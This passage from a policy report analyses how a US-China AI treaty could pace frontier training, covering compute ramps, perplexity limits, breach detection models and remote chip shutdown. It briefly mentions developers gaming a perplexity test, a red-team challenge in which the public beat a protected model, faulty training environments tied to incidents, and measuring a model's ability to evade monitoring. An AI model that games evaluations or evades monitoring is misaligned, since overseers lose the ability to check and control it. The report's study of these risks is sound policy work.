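Sharing would give China, as the follower, access to American methods. If those methods are seven months ahead and improve threefold a year, publishing them would make Chinese chips about 1.9 times as effective. At Ho's estimate of tenfold a year, the figure would be 3.8. Either gain would be smaller than the American advantage in installed compute. China already learns a good deal from American laboratories, so a sharing term would partly speed up that learning.

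The United States could withdraw access to chips, but it could never take back the methods it had shared. Davidson points out that if *Plan A* collapsed and each side destroyed the other's new data centres, China would return to its old disadvantage in compute but would keep everything it had learned. He worries that China's industrial strength could then put it in the lead. The AI Futures Project intends some of this levelling. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the plan's aims.

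The United States would learn about Chinese work. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials already argue that even much more limited talks about safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

Chinese companies release almost all of their models openly, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, so American researchers can already examine many finished Chinese models. Full transparency would also give them the training code, the failed experiments and the work of any closed laboratory. That access would be most valuable to a US government that feared a secret Chinese project, but it would help only if China had declared the project.

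### What the two countries have shared so far

American and Chinese researchers have cooperated much more than their governments. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, and kept that position through 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers still had no foreign co-author. Chinese companies also publish some of their methods for their own reasons. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it trained the model, though this was mainly capability research.

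Official exchanges have been narrow. Governments left China out of the international network of AI safety institutes they set up in November 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software weaknesses, and the company gave selected organisations access to the model so they could improve their defences. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, none of these organisations was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

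The following month, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to begin a government dialogue on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander warned that both sides would need to send technical experts. At talks in Geneva in 2024, the United States had sent mostly specialists, while China had sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion had drifted into trade disputes. In September, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) suggested shared AI research as one possible result of the dialogue.

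The September summit produced the incident channel instead. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed it the next day in a one-page statement that ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described as light on details. In November, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also share testing methods through the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would put them at the second level of the scale, although they could share testing methods without sharing the results.

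After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not present the dialogue as a step towards sharing more. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

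## Writing the schedule for raising compute limits

Even if the two countries shared all their research, both could start giant training runs on the day a pause ended. A ramp, which raises the compute limit in steps, would prevent this. No government has published such a schedule for AI, so the evidence on how to write one comes from proposals, arithmetic and the end dates in older treaties.

### What the limit applies to

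The simplest ramp limits the size of any single training run, measured in FLOP. Inspectors can calculate that size if they know how many chips the run uses and for how long.

The treaty has to define a training run carefully, because developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. If a limit didn't count the compute used to generate those attempts, a developer with INTELLECT-2's split between attempts and training could put five times the permitted compute into a model. The definition should also include compute that other models use to write the model's training data.

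Some capability gains would still fall outside the limit. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes training compute as an increasingly unreliable proxy for capability, partly because tools such as web search can make a model more capable after training. It suggests reviewing compute measures periodically and updating them if they no longer capture what drives progress. A treaty could schedule such a review before each increase in the limit.

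Negotiators could instead limit total research compute, which covers all of a developer's training and experiments. This would also slow the search for better methods, whereas a limit only on the largest run would let a well-equipped laboratory carry out a hundred permitted runs and compare the results. But inspectors would have to separate research from serving customers, which uses the same chips. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. A treaty would need comparable figures from every large American and Chinese laboratory.

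A limit on measured capability would come closest to addressing what worries governments, but a developer might not learn that it had crossed the limit until after training the model. Finke thinks a good enough capability limit might not need a schedule for relaxing it, because it would target the danger directly. But nobody has defined capability levels in a way that developers couldn't game. For now, a compute limit is better, and capability tests can help governments decide when to raise it.

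### How fast the limit rises

Suppose the limit at the restart equals the largest training run before the pause. Installed compute has kept growing, so the chips could support a larger run. The time the limit takes to catch up with the chips is:

t = P ln h / (12 ln 2 / d − ln h)

t is in years, P is the length of the pause in years, h is the yearly growth factor of installed compute, d is the number of months the limit takes to double, and ln is the natural logarithm. By time t, installed compute has grown for P + t years, by a factor of h^(P + t). The limit has doubled 12t/d times, so it has grown by a factor of 2^(12t/d). Setting these two factors equal gives the formula.

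For example, suppose a pause lasts two years and installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year during and after it. If the limit starts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's training run, the chips could already support a run 6.25 times as large, or 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, when training restarts. A limit that doubles every four months reaches 4 × 10²⁷ after a year and 1.6 × 10²⁸ after 20 months. By then the chips could support only 1.4 × 10²⁸, so the limit no longer restricts training. The formula gives a slightly shorter time, 1.6 years, because it assumes the limit rises smoothly.

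The table compares four speeds for raising the compute limit. The third column is based on the assumption that methods improve threefold a year. In the last column, the limit starts at a ninth of the old frontier to offset two years of such improvement.

| Limit doubles every | Yearly rise in the limit | Yearly rise in effective compute | Years to catch up, starting at the old frontier | Years to catch up, starting at a ninth of it |
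|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16-fold | 48-fold | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 24-fold | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 12-fold | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 6-fold | Never | Never |

Before the pause, training compute grew about fivefold a year and effective compute about 15-fold. A ramp that catches up in a year would let effective compute grow three times as fast as it did before the pause. Doubling the compute limit every six months would keep progress slightly below the old pace, but the ramp would have to stay in place for almost four years.

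If the limit takes longer than about nine months to double, it never catches up with the compute available from the chips, because that compute grows faster. With a doubling every 12 months, the chips could support a training run 6 times the limit at the restart and 15 times the limit four years later. The possible jump in training compute if the agreement collapsed would therefore grow each year.

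Limiting new chips would make a slow ramp easier to sustain. If a cap held growth in installed compute to 1.5-fold a year after the restart, a limit doubling every six months would catch up with installed compute in 1.9 years, instead of 3.9 without the cap. Small errors in the growth estimate also matter. Using Epoch AI's current estimate of 2.6-fold a year, catching up without the cap would take 4.4 years rather than 3.9. A treaty should therefore let negotiators recalculate the schedule from the actual chip count at the restart.

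If a government quadrupled one project's share of the chips, a compute limit that doubled every four months would take 2.8 years to catch up with what the project could train.

Better training methods raise capability even if the compute limit stays fixed. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer restarting at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after a two-year pause could train a model that would have taken 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP before it. Starting at a ninth of the old frontier, about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would cancel that gain. But the rate of improvement is so uncertain that negotiators could easily set the starting limit several times too high or too low. Setting it too low would be safer, because they could raise it after testing the first models.

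### The size and length of each step

A limit that rises eightfold once a year grows at the same average rate as one that doubles every four months. The yearly schedule would give inspectors fewer changes to check, but each rise would start a small race to be first to use the higher limit.

Epoch AI's capability index gives a rough idea of how much a step might matter. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year over the same period, each doubling added about 3.6 points. In December 2025 the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 7 points, or two doublings. The first country to use a fourfold step might therefore gain a lead of about the same size. This conversion may not hold for future models, but it is a reason to keep each step to a doubling or less.

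Each step also has to last long enough for governments to learn from it. If the limit doubled every three months, it would rise before a cluster of 100,000 chips had finished a five-month run the size of Grok 4's. A larger cluster would finish sooner, but if testing took three months and the governments needed two more to study the results and decide, a step would still last nearly six months, including training.

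Later steps may need to last longer. Stein-Perlman argues in an essay for AI Impacts that time is especially valuable for safety work when developers are close to building very dangerous models, because researchers then have stronger models to study and understand the problem better. A schedule could begin with doublings every six months and slow down once models passed an agreed test of, say, their ability to do AI research. As the arithmetic above shows, the gap between the limit and the chips would then start to grow again unless a cap on new chips stayed in force.

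### Perplexity as a measure of progress

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity to capture some of the progress that a compute limit misses. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. Researchers often use its logarithm, which they call pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

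In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. He suggested that they agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He also published OpenAI's scores, although doing so would help competitors.

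Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they proposed that limits on superintelligence could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a laboratory must show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They didn't say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

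The proposal is addressed to laboratories, but governments could also use perplexity to set the limits in a ramp. Its main advantage over compute is that it reflects improvements in pretraining methods. If a developer learns to get the same result with a third of the compute, it could build a stronger model under a FLOP limit, but would have to stop at the same score under a perplexity limit. Developers can also track loss during a run, so they could stop before crossing the limit.

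Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal in his December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic scored their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

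Kaplan also objects that developers could change their training in ways that worsened the score without weakening the model. They would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, from Kaplan's reply, that laboratories could use the time under a pretraining limit to find better ways to train. This applies equally to a ramp.

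OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's first objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over that time, OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index rose from about 126 to 152. A change in how the models divide text into pieces may distort the chart, but a perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would probably have allowed most of that progress.

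Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight scores rose by 13.3. On these figures, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts the figure would necessarily carry over to closed models, especially if a cap pushed developers to work harder on everything else.

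A more basic problem for a treaty between rivals is that a government could game the test by making a capable model score badly. Perplexity depends on the probability a model gives to the text that comes next, so giving zero probability to something that then appears ruins the score. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. Inspectors would spot that trick, but a government's scientists might find subtler ones.

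Members of the AI Futures Project also raise the gaming problem in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). They conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing AI, and could form part of a wider system. They also list difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledged, including comparing scores between laboratories and not knowing how low perplexity can go.

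A ramp could use perplexity as a second limit alongside compute. The FLOP limit would cover reinforcement learning if it counted the attempts, and the perplexity limit would restrict gains from better pretraining. Neither would restrict gains from better methods of reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, which could help fill this gap. These measures apply to finished models, so they would work best as tests that developers had to pass before the next step.

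### Dates or conditions

The limit can rise on fixed dates, or when the parties meet a relaxation condition, a test that must be satisfied first. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- accuracy, or how well the condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it without reducing the danger;
- verifiability, or whether all parties can tell that someone has met it;
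- sovereignty, or how much freedom each country keeps to change its mind;
- precedent, or whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

The table gives his ratings for five options.

| What allows the limit to rise or the agreement to end | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
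| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. It would also invite the last-minute preparation that Finke warns about and make the renewal decision a target for lobbying. On a ramp, each date would raise the limit by only one step, so companies would have less to prepare for. But a company could still build for the final step from the first day.

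Progress in safety is the most accurate condition in his table and the hardest to define. A council of experts could judge it, but governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much caution they require. A more specific condition could be that a model resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a study in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all the tasks within five days. If the limit had depended on the private test, it would have risen just before the public showed that the protection was inadequate.

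Incidents are easier to count, but their absence is weak evidence about stronger models that nobody has trained yet. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident deliberately. Finke rates the no-incident condition highly for verifiability, which seems generous, since he also acknowledges that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as leaders feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that fear it less would care more about the other three criteria, and a date does well on two of them. Precedent also favours dates. Finke examined eight international agreements or pairs of agreements, including nuclear, naval and environmental treaties, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty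 once its goal was achieved.

A condition can end a limit as suddenly as a date can, if meeting it removes every restriction at once. Choosing between dates and conditions is therefore separate from choosing between a single end and a series of steps. A ramp can combine dates and conditions by requiring both a minimum wait and a safety test before each step. For example, the limit might double only after at least six months had passed since the last step and both countries' inspectors had tested the strongest models trained under the current limit.

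Finke recommends deciding later on the conditions for relaxing the limit on training. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. The governments would have to approve them. If the governments couldn't agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. His model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which countries committed to studying the ozone layer before they had agreed on binding cuts. Unlike the convention, Finke's agreement would impose a limit from the first day.

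The delay would make the restart harder. If installed compute grew 2.5-fold a year for five years, the chips could support a run almost 100 times as large as the old frontier. A limit doubling every four months would then need nearly four years to catch up with the growing stock of chips. If the governments let the agreement end without approving any conditions, there would be no ramp. They could avoid this by writing a slow ramp into the original treaty that would take effect if they failed to agree on a better one.

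Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. This notice period matches the fastest build time for a large data centre, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement started building one to catch up. Most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites had a longer notice period.

Four months' notice of withdrawal is too short for a ramp between two rivals. Either country could abandon a four-year schedule and start a full-size run four months later. The other would have time to build a 100,000-chip cluster if it matched the fastest construction so far, but not a gigawatt site. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice. The agreement could instead keep a departing country bound by the ramp for a fixed period, though governments would be less willing to sign something they couldn't leave quickly. Finke himself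 would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

### Plan A's common ceiling and who decides

Of the published plans, *Plan A* has the closest thing to a ramp, a shared ceiling on capability that rises at the same rate for both countries. According to Astral Codex Ten, the ceiling starts rising in the early 2030s, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. Once it stops rising in the mid-2030s, researchers use the strongest permitted systems to work on alignment.

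The plan aims to go as fast as safety allows because delay is also dangerous. The agreement might collapse, a hidden project might catch up, and cheaper chips and better methods would eventually let small groups train dangerous models. These are good reasons to plan an end to the ramp, but they don't determine how long the ramp should last.

Under a common ceiling, the two countries would still train at different speeds. If the ceiling were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Colossus 2 could complete a run of that size in about two weeks, while Huawei's Horinger site would need six months. China could link several sites or build larger ones if the treaty allowed it. Otherwise, American companies would have months to improve and sell each new generation of models before a Chinese company using a single site like Horinger finished training its own. A minimum time between increases in the ceiling would let the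 slower country catch up before the next one.

The plan relies on bargaining between leaders. In one example, the AI Futures Project imagines a Chinese company making progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model gain new abilities while people are using it. American regulators want to ban it because they can't test abilities that a model doesn't have yet. Chinese regulators consider it safe. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

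The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this leaves the outcome to whoever has more power. It contrasts the plan with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures for settling disputes should produce different results than a contest of strength would. It argues that the plan's lack of such procedures is probably not an accident, since any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want other countries to cast the deciding vote.

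That objection applies especially to a ramp, because the governments would face the same decision every few months. With only two parties, voting cannot break a deadlock, so the treaty has to specify what happens to the limit if they disagree. If the limit stays where it is, either country can block a step, and a country whose chip stock is growing faster may gain by doing so. If the limit rises automatically unless both object, the less cautious government can raise it over the other's objection.

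A compromise would let the limit rise slowly during a dispute. It might double every four months if both governments approve and every 12 months if they don't, so neither side could stop progress completely or force the faster rate. But doubling every 12 months is slower than the nine-month threshold, so the overhang would grow while they disagreed. A joint technical panel could narrow disputes by reporting whether models had passed the agreed tests. The governments would then decide only whether to accept its findings, but that would still be a political choice, since either could reject a report it disliked.

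### End dates in the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the best-known example of an arms-control agreement whose limits expire in stages. Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to at most 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. For ten years it could use only 5,060 centrifuges, all of an old type, to enrich uranium. It had about 19,000 installed before the deal.

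These limits took effect in January 2016, so the centrifuge limit would have ended in January 2026 and the stockpile limit in January 2031. Between those dates, Iran could have added enrichment capacity while its stockpile stayed small. The Obama administration estimated that the deal would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year. But Obama acknowledged in an April 2015 interview that advanced centrifuges could reduce that time almost to zero by about the thirteenth year.

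An AI treaty that lifted its cap on chips several years before its limit on training would create a similar period, in which training remained restricted but each country could break out faster every year. Tying the two limits together would be safer, so that neither side could add many more chips than the next step required.

Critics made the end dates their main argument. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress in March 2015 that the planned deal would free Iran to build a large enrichment programme after about a decade. Supporters replied that some inspections would continue for 20 or 25 years, and that Iran's promise not to seek nuclear weapons had no end date. When Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, he called the expiry provisions unacceptable. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main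 limits.

Iran exceeded the stockpile limit in July 2019 and began enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021. By June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites, it had more than 400 kilograms at that level. The deal barely lasted two years, as Astral Codex Ten points out, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the main limits had expired on schedule. Its failure is better evidence that a distant end date can weaken political support for an agreement long before the date arrives.

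The deal also set some restrictions outside the main nuclear limits to end after eight years, or earlier if inspectors concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. An AI treaty could instead make each step wait for both the scheduled date and a successful test. That would answer the complaint that restrictions expire regardless of how the other side behaves, but it would also let a government delay the restart by disputing the test.

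The deal had an unusual rule for disputes, which made the return of sanctions the default. If a participant complained to the UN Security Council that Iran had seriously failed to meet its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by blocking action. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire, and declared the sanctions back in force in September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move.

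A ramp could work similarly, with the limit returning to its previous level after a set time unless both governments voted to keep the new one. But unlike restored sanctions, which can cut off trade again, a lower training limit would not affect models that companies had already trained. The treaty would also have to restrict the use of models trained under the higher limit, at least until the governments had settled their dispute.

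## Detecting and answering a breach

A government can secretly break a chip cap, a cluster limit or a ramp, and keep gaining an advantage until its rival finds out and responds. The limits therefore work only if the rival can respond before it loses its position. Nuclear negotiators had the same problem. In a 1989 paper, American officials working on the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan cites the paper in his model of a pause, which calculates how much time a country would have to respond and when that time would become too short.

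### The response window

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop research that makes models stronger and continue their safety research. The follower then resumes in secret, while the leader stays paused until it finds the breach and restarts its own programme. The response window is the time the follower needs to pass the leader's frozen models, minus the time the leader needs to restart.

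In Gan's model, the follower starts the pause six months behind the leader and needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project's estimates and fitted the model to them. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas. Picking up those ideas closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. As the gap shrinks, there is less left to copy, so the follower closes the last part mostly through its own, slower research.

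In the model, installed compute doubles every six months even while both countries obey the rules. A later breakout can therefore use more chips, although the gap between the two countries' AI models hasn't changed. The window falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a breach would be fast enough if it began on the first day of the pause, but if it began a year later, they would find it after the follower had already overtaken.

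### How much monitoring is enough

To work out when cheating pays, Gan gives each country a value for four outcomes.

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These values come from assumptions about what governments want. Survival is worth 1 and control of the technology a further 4, which the two countries split equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

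A country that cheats and gets caught in time ends up in a race, which is worth 1.0. A successful breakout is worth 2.2 more than the race, and keeping the agreement is worth 1.5 more. Cheating is therefore worth trying only if the chance of escaping detection is above 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 68 percent, so the other country needs only a 32 percent chance of finding the breach within the window.

If monitoring would produce an average of m findings a month while a country was cheating, and the window is w months, the chance of escaping is e^(−mw). Keeping it at or below 68 percent requires:

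m ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

The figure 0.383 measures the temptation to break out. With a 12-month window, deterring a breakout requires 0.383 ÷ 12, or about 0.032, findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take an average of 31 months to find a breach.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because neither country will spend more on it than the agreement is worth. Gan assumes monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Since each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, it will pay for at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The two limits are equal when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The table shows both limits over a planned 36-month pause.

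| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement can hold until month 18.9. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would still be possible, but the burden of that monitoring would leave each country worse off than in a race, where its payoff is 1.0. Even before month 18.9, the agreement isn't guaranteed to hold, because a country that expects the other to race does best by racing too.

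Deterring a breakout takes much less monitoring than reliably catching one. At the minimum level needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A 90 percent chance of catching a breakout within 12 months would require about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate the parties in the model would pay for. A government that believed a single successful breakout would be fatal would want the higher rate.

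### What would change the date

The date is sensitive to almost everything a negotiator might influence, as Gan finds by changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
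| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 32 percent. Applying that cut to the 10 percent risk in the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months becomes long enough. The benefit would disappear if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

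Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect. The agreement then holds until month 31.8, when the scheduled restart is too close for a breakout to overtake the leader before it happens.

A stockpile cap that stopped compute from growing would presumably also stop a secret programme's catch-up time from shrinking, though Gan doesn't model such a cap. A secret programme launched in month 24 would have no more chips than one launched on the first day, so it would need at least as long to catch up. For this to hold, the cap would have to limit hidden chips as well as declared ones.

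Even then, better methods could keep shrinking the window. The model assumes that complying countries stop all research that makes AI stronger, but a halt on training alone would let much of that research continue. If methods improved threefold a year and a secret project could use them all, its effective compute would double every 7.6 months. The window would then shrink almost as fast as in the baseline, even with no new chips. If installed compute also grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, effective compute would double about every four months, and cooperation would end somewhere between months 10.9 and 18.9.

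### How far to trust the dates

Two rivals of nearly equal strength would have far less time than in the baseline. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for at the baseline price. At half that price, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and an agreement could at least begin.

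China's own research may be more productive than the baseline assumes. The baseline follower's research is only as productive as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, while estimates that the US has five or ten times China's compute would put China at 10 to 20 percent. Gan tests followers that do more of their own research and copy less. When their research corresponds to about 7 percent of the leader's compute, the agreement lasts until month 8.0, and at about 18 percent it lasts only until month 2.5. But a secret project could use only the chips its government had hidden, unless it risked using declared ones. The baseline may describe a project limited to hidden chips reasonably well.

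The exact dates deserve little weight. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is equally arbitrary. The model leaves out false alarms and treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen models. But in one simulation where the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader is still the first to build AI better than top human experts. The results therefore apply only if even a temporary lead is worth having, for example because a government could use it before its rival recovered.

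The model has a more important gap for the end of a pause because it doesn't fully account for a scheduled restart. Its payoffs assume that a breakout has time to succeed before the pause ends. A breakout that starts in the final months may not, but a government could still cheat to get a head start on the sprint, and the payoffs don't include the value of that head start.

The direction of the results is more certain than the dates. If chips or usable methods keep improving while models do not, a rival can catch up faster, so inspectors have to detect a breach sooner. A treaty could therefore shorten the detection deadline each year, or schedule the restart before the time available for detection becomes too short.

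### Suspending steps, resuming training and imposing sanctions

Finding a breach helps only if a government has a response it is willing to use. The mildest is to suspend the next step of the ramp. This suits late declarations or a refused inspection, because it causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. But the limit applies to both countries, so the one that obeyed the rules would also have to wait. Suspension also would not stop a government that was already ignoring the limit.

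In Gan's model, a government responds to a breakout by resuming training. The threat is believable because a race is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting is worth only 0.6. But if racing is dangerous enough, a government might prefer to wait even after catching its rival cheating. Gan's simulations, which use the AI Futures Project's risk estimates, put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80 percent, compared with 40 percent in the model. With the simulated risks, the leader would not restart until about six months of safety research had made a race more survivable. The agreement could then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

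The limits on clusters lengthen the preparation needed for a large training run. This slows a sprint, but it would also slow a country that resumed training in response to a breach. If the leader had to build a new cluster of 100,000 chips, it would need about four months at the fastest pace so far. Interpolating between Gan's figures suggests that the agreement would then hold for only about the first four months. The leader would be better able to respond if the limits relied on sealed cables, which a government could reconnect in days or weeks, than if it had to build a new cluster, although its rival could reconnect its own cables just as quickly.

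Sanctions can pressure a government without starting a race. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests tariffs and extra trade controls for activity that worries a rival but doesn't threaten its survival. Sanctions work too slowly to stop a breakout that takes only a few months, and they usually also hurt the economy of the country imposing them. They are better suited to persuading a government to readmit inspectors or abandon an early-stage project.

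All these responses work much better before a forbidden model exists. A response after training has finished might prevent the next model but would not remove the one already built. Barnett warns that a country that has trained a dangerous model may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy, even if it has. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive.

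### Remote shutdown

A faster response would be to switch off the rival's chips. Under *Plan A*, new American chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and new Chinese chips would need such messages from the United States. Either government could disable the other's new chips without military force by stopping its messages.

How quickly the chips stop depends on how long each message remains valid. Chips that needed a new message every hour would stop within an hour of the last one, while chips that needed one a month could finish a large training run before stopping. But short intervals would make ordinary services more fragile, since a broken connection could shut down a hospital's AI system.

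Each government would have to trust that its rival had not secretly disabled the mechanism. Kokotajlo acknowledges that someone might hack the codes or build in a backdoor, and that politicians are right to be suspicious of technical solutions they can't check for themselves. The mechanism would also have no effect on smuggled chips that never had it, or on chips made before the deal unless their owners could add it later.

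### Mutually assured compute destruction

*Plan A* therefore backs up the codes with a physical threat, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could seize or destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They suggest putting data centres far from where people live to reduce the danger to civilians. Their version needs no treaty because it relies on data centres already being vulnerable, whereas *Plan A* would make them vulnerable by agreement.

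The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country could send troops across the border to seize the other's data centres. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips first to prevent their capture. Either way, neither country would have to fire missiles at the other's territory. He contrasts this with an attack on the data centres of Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, which could easily lead to a world war.

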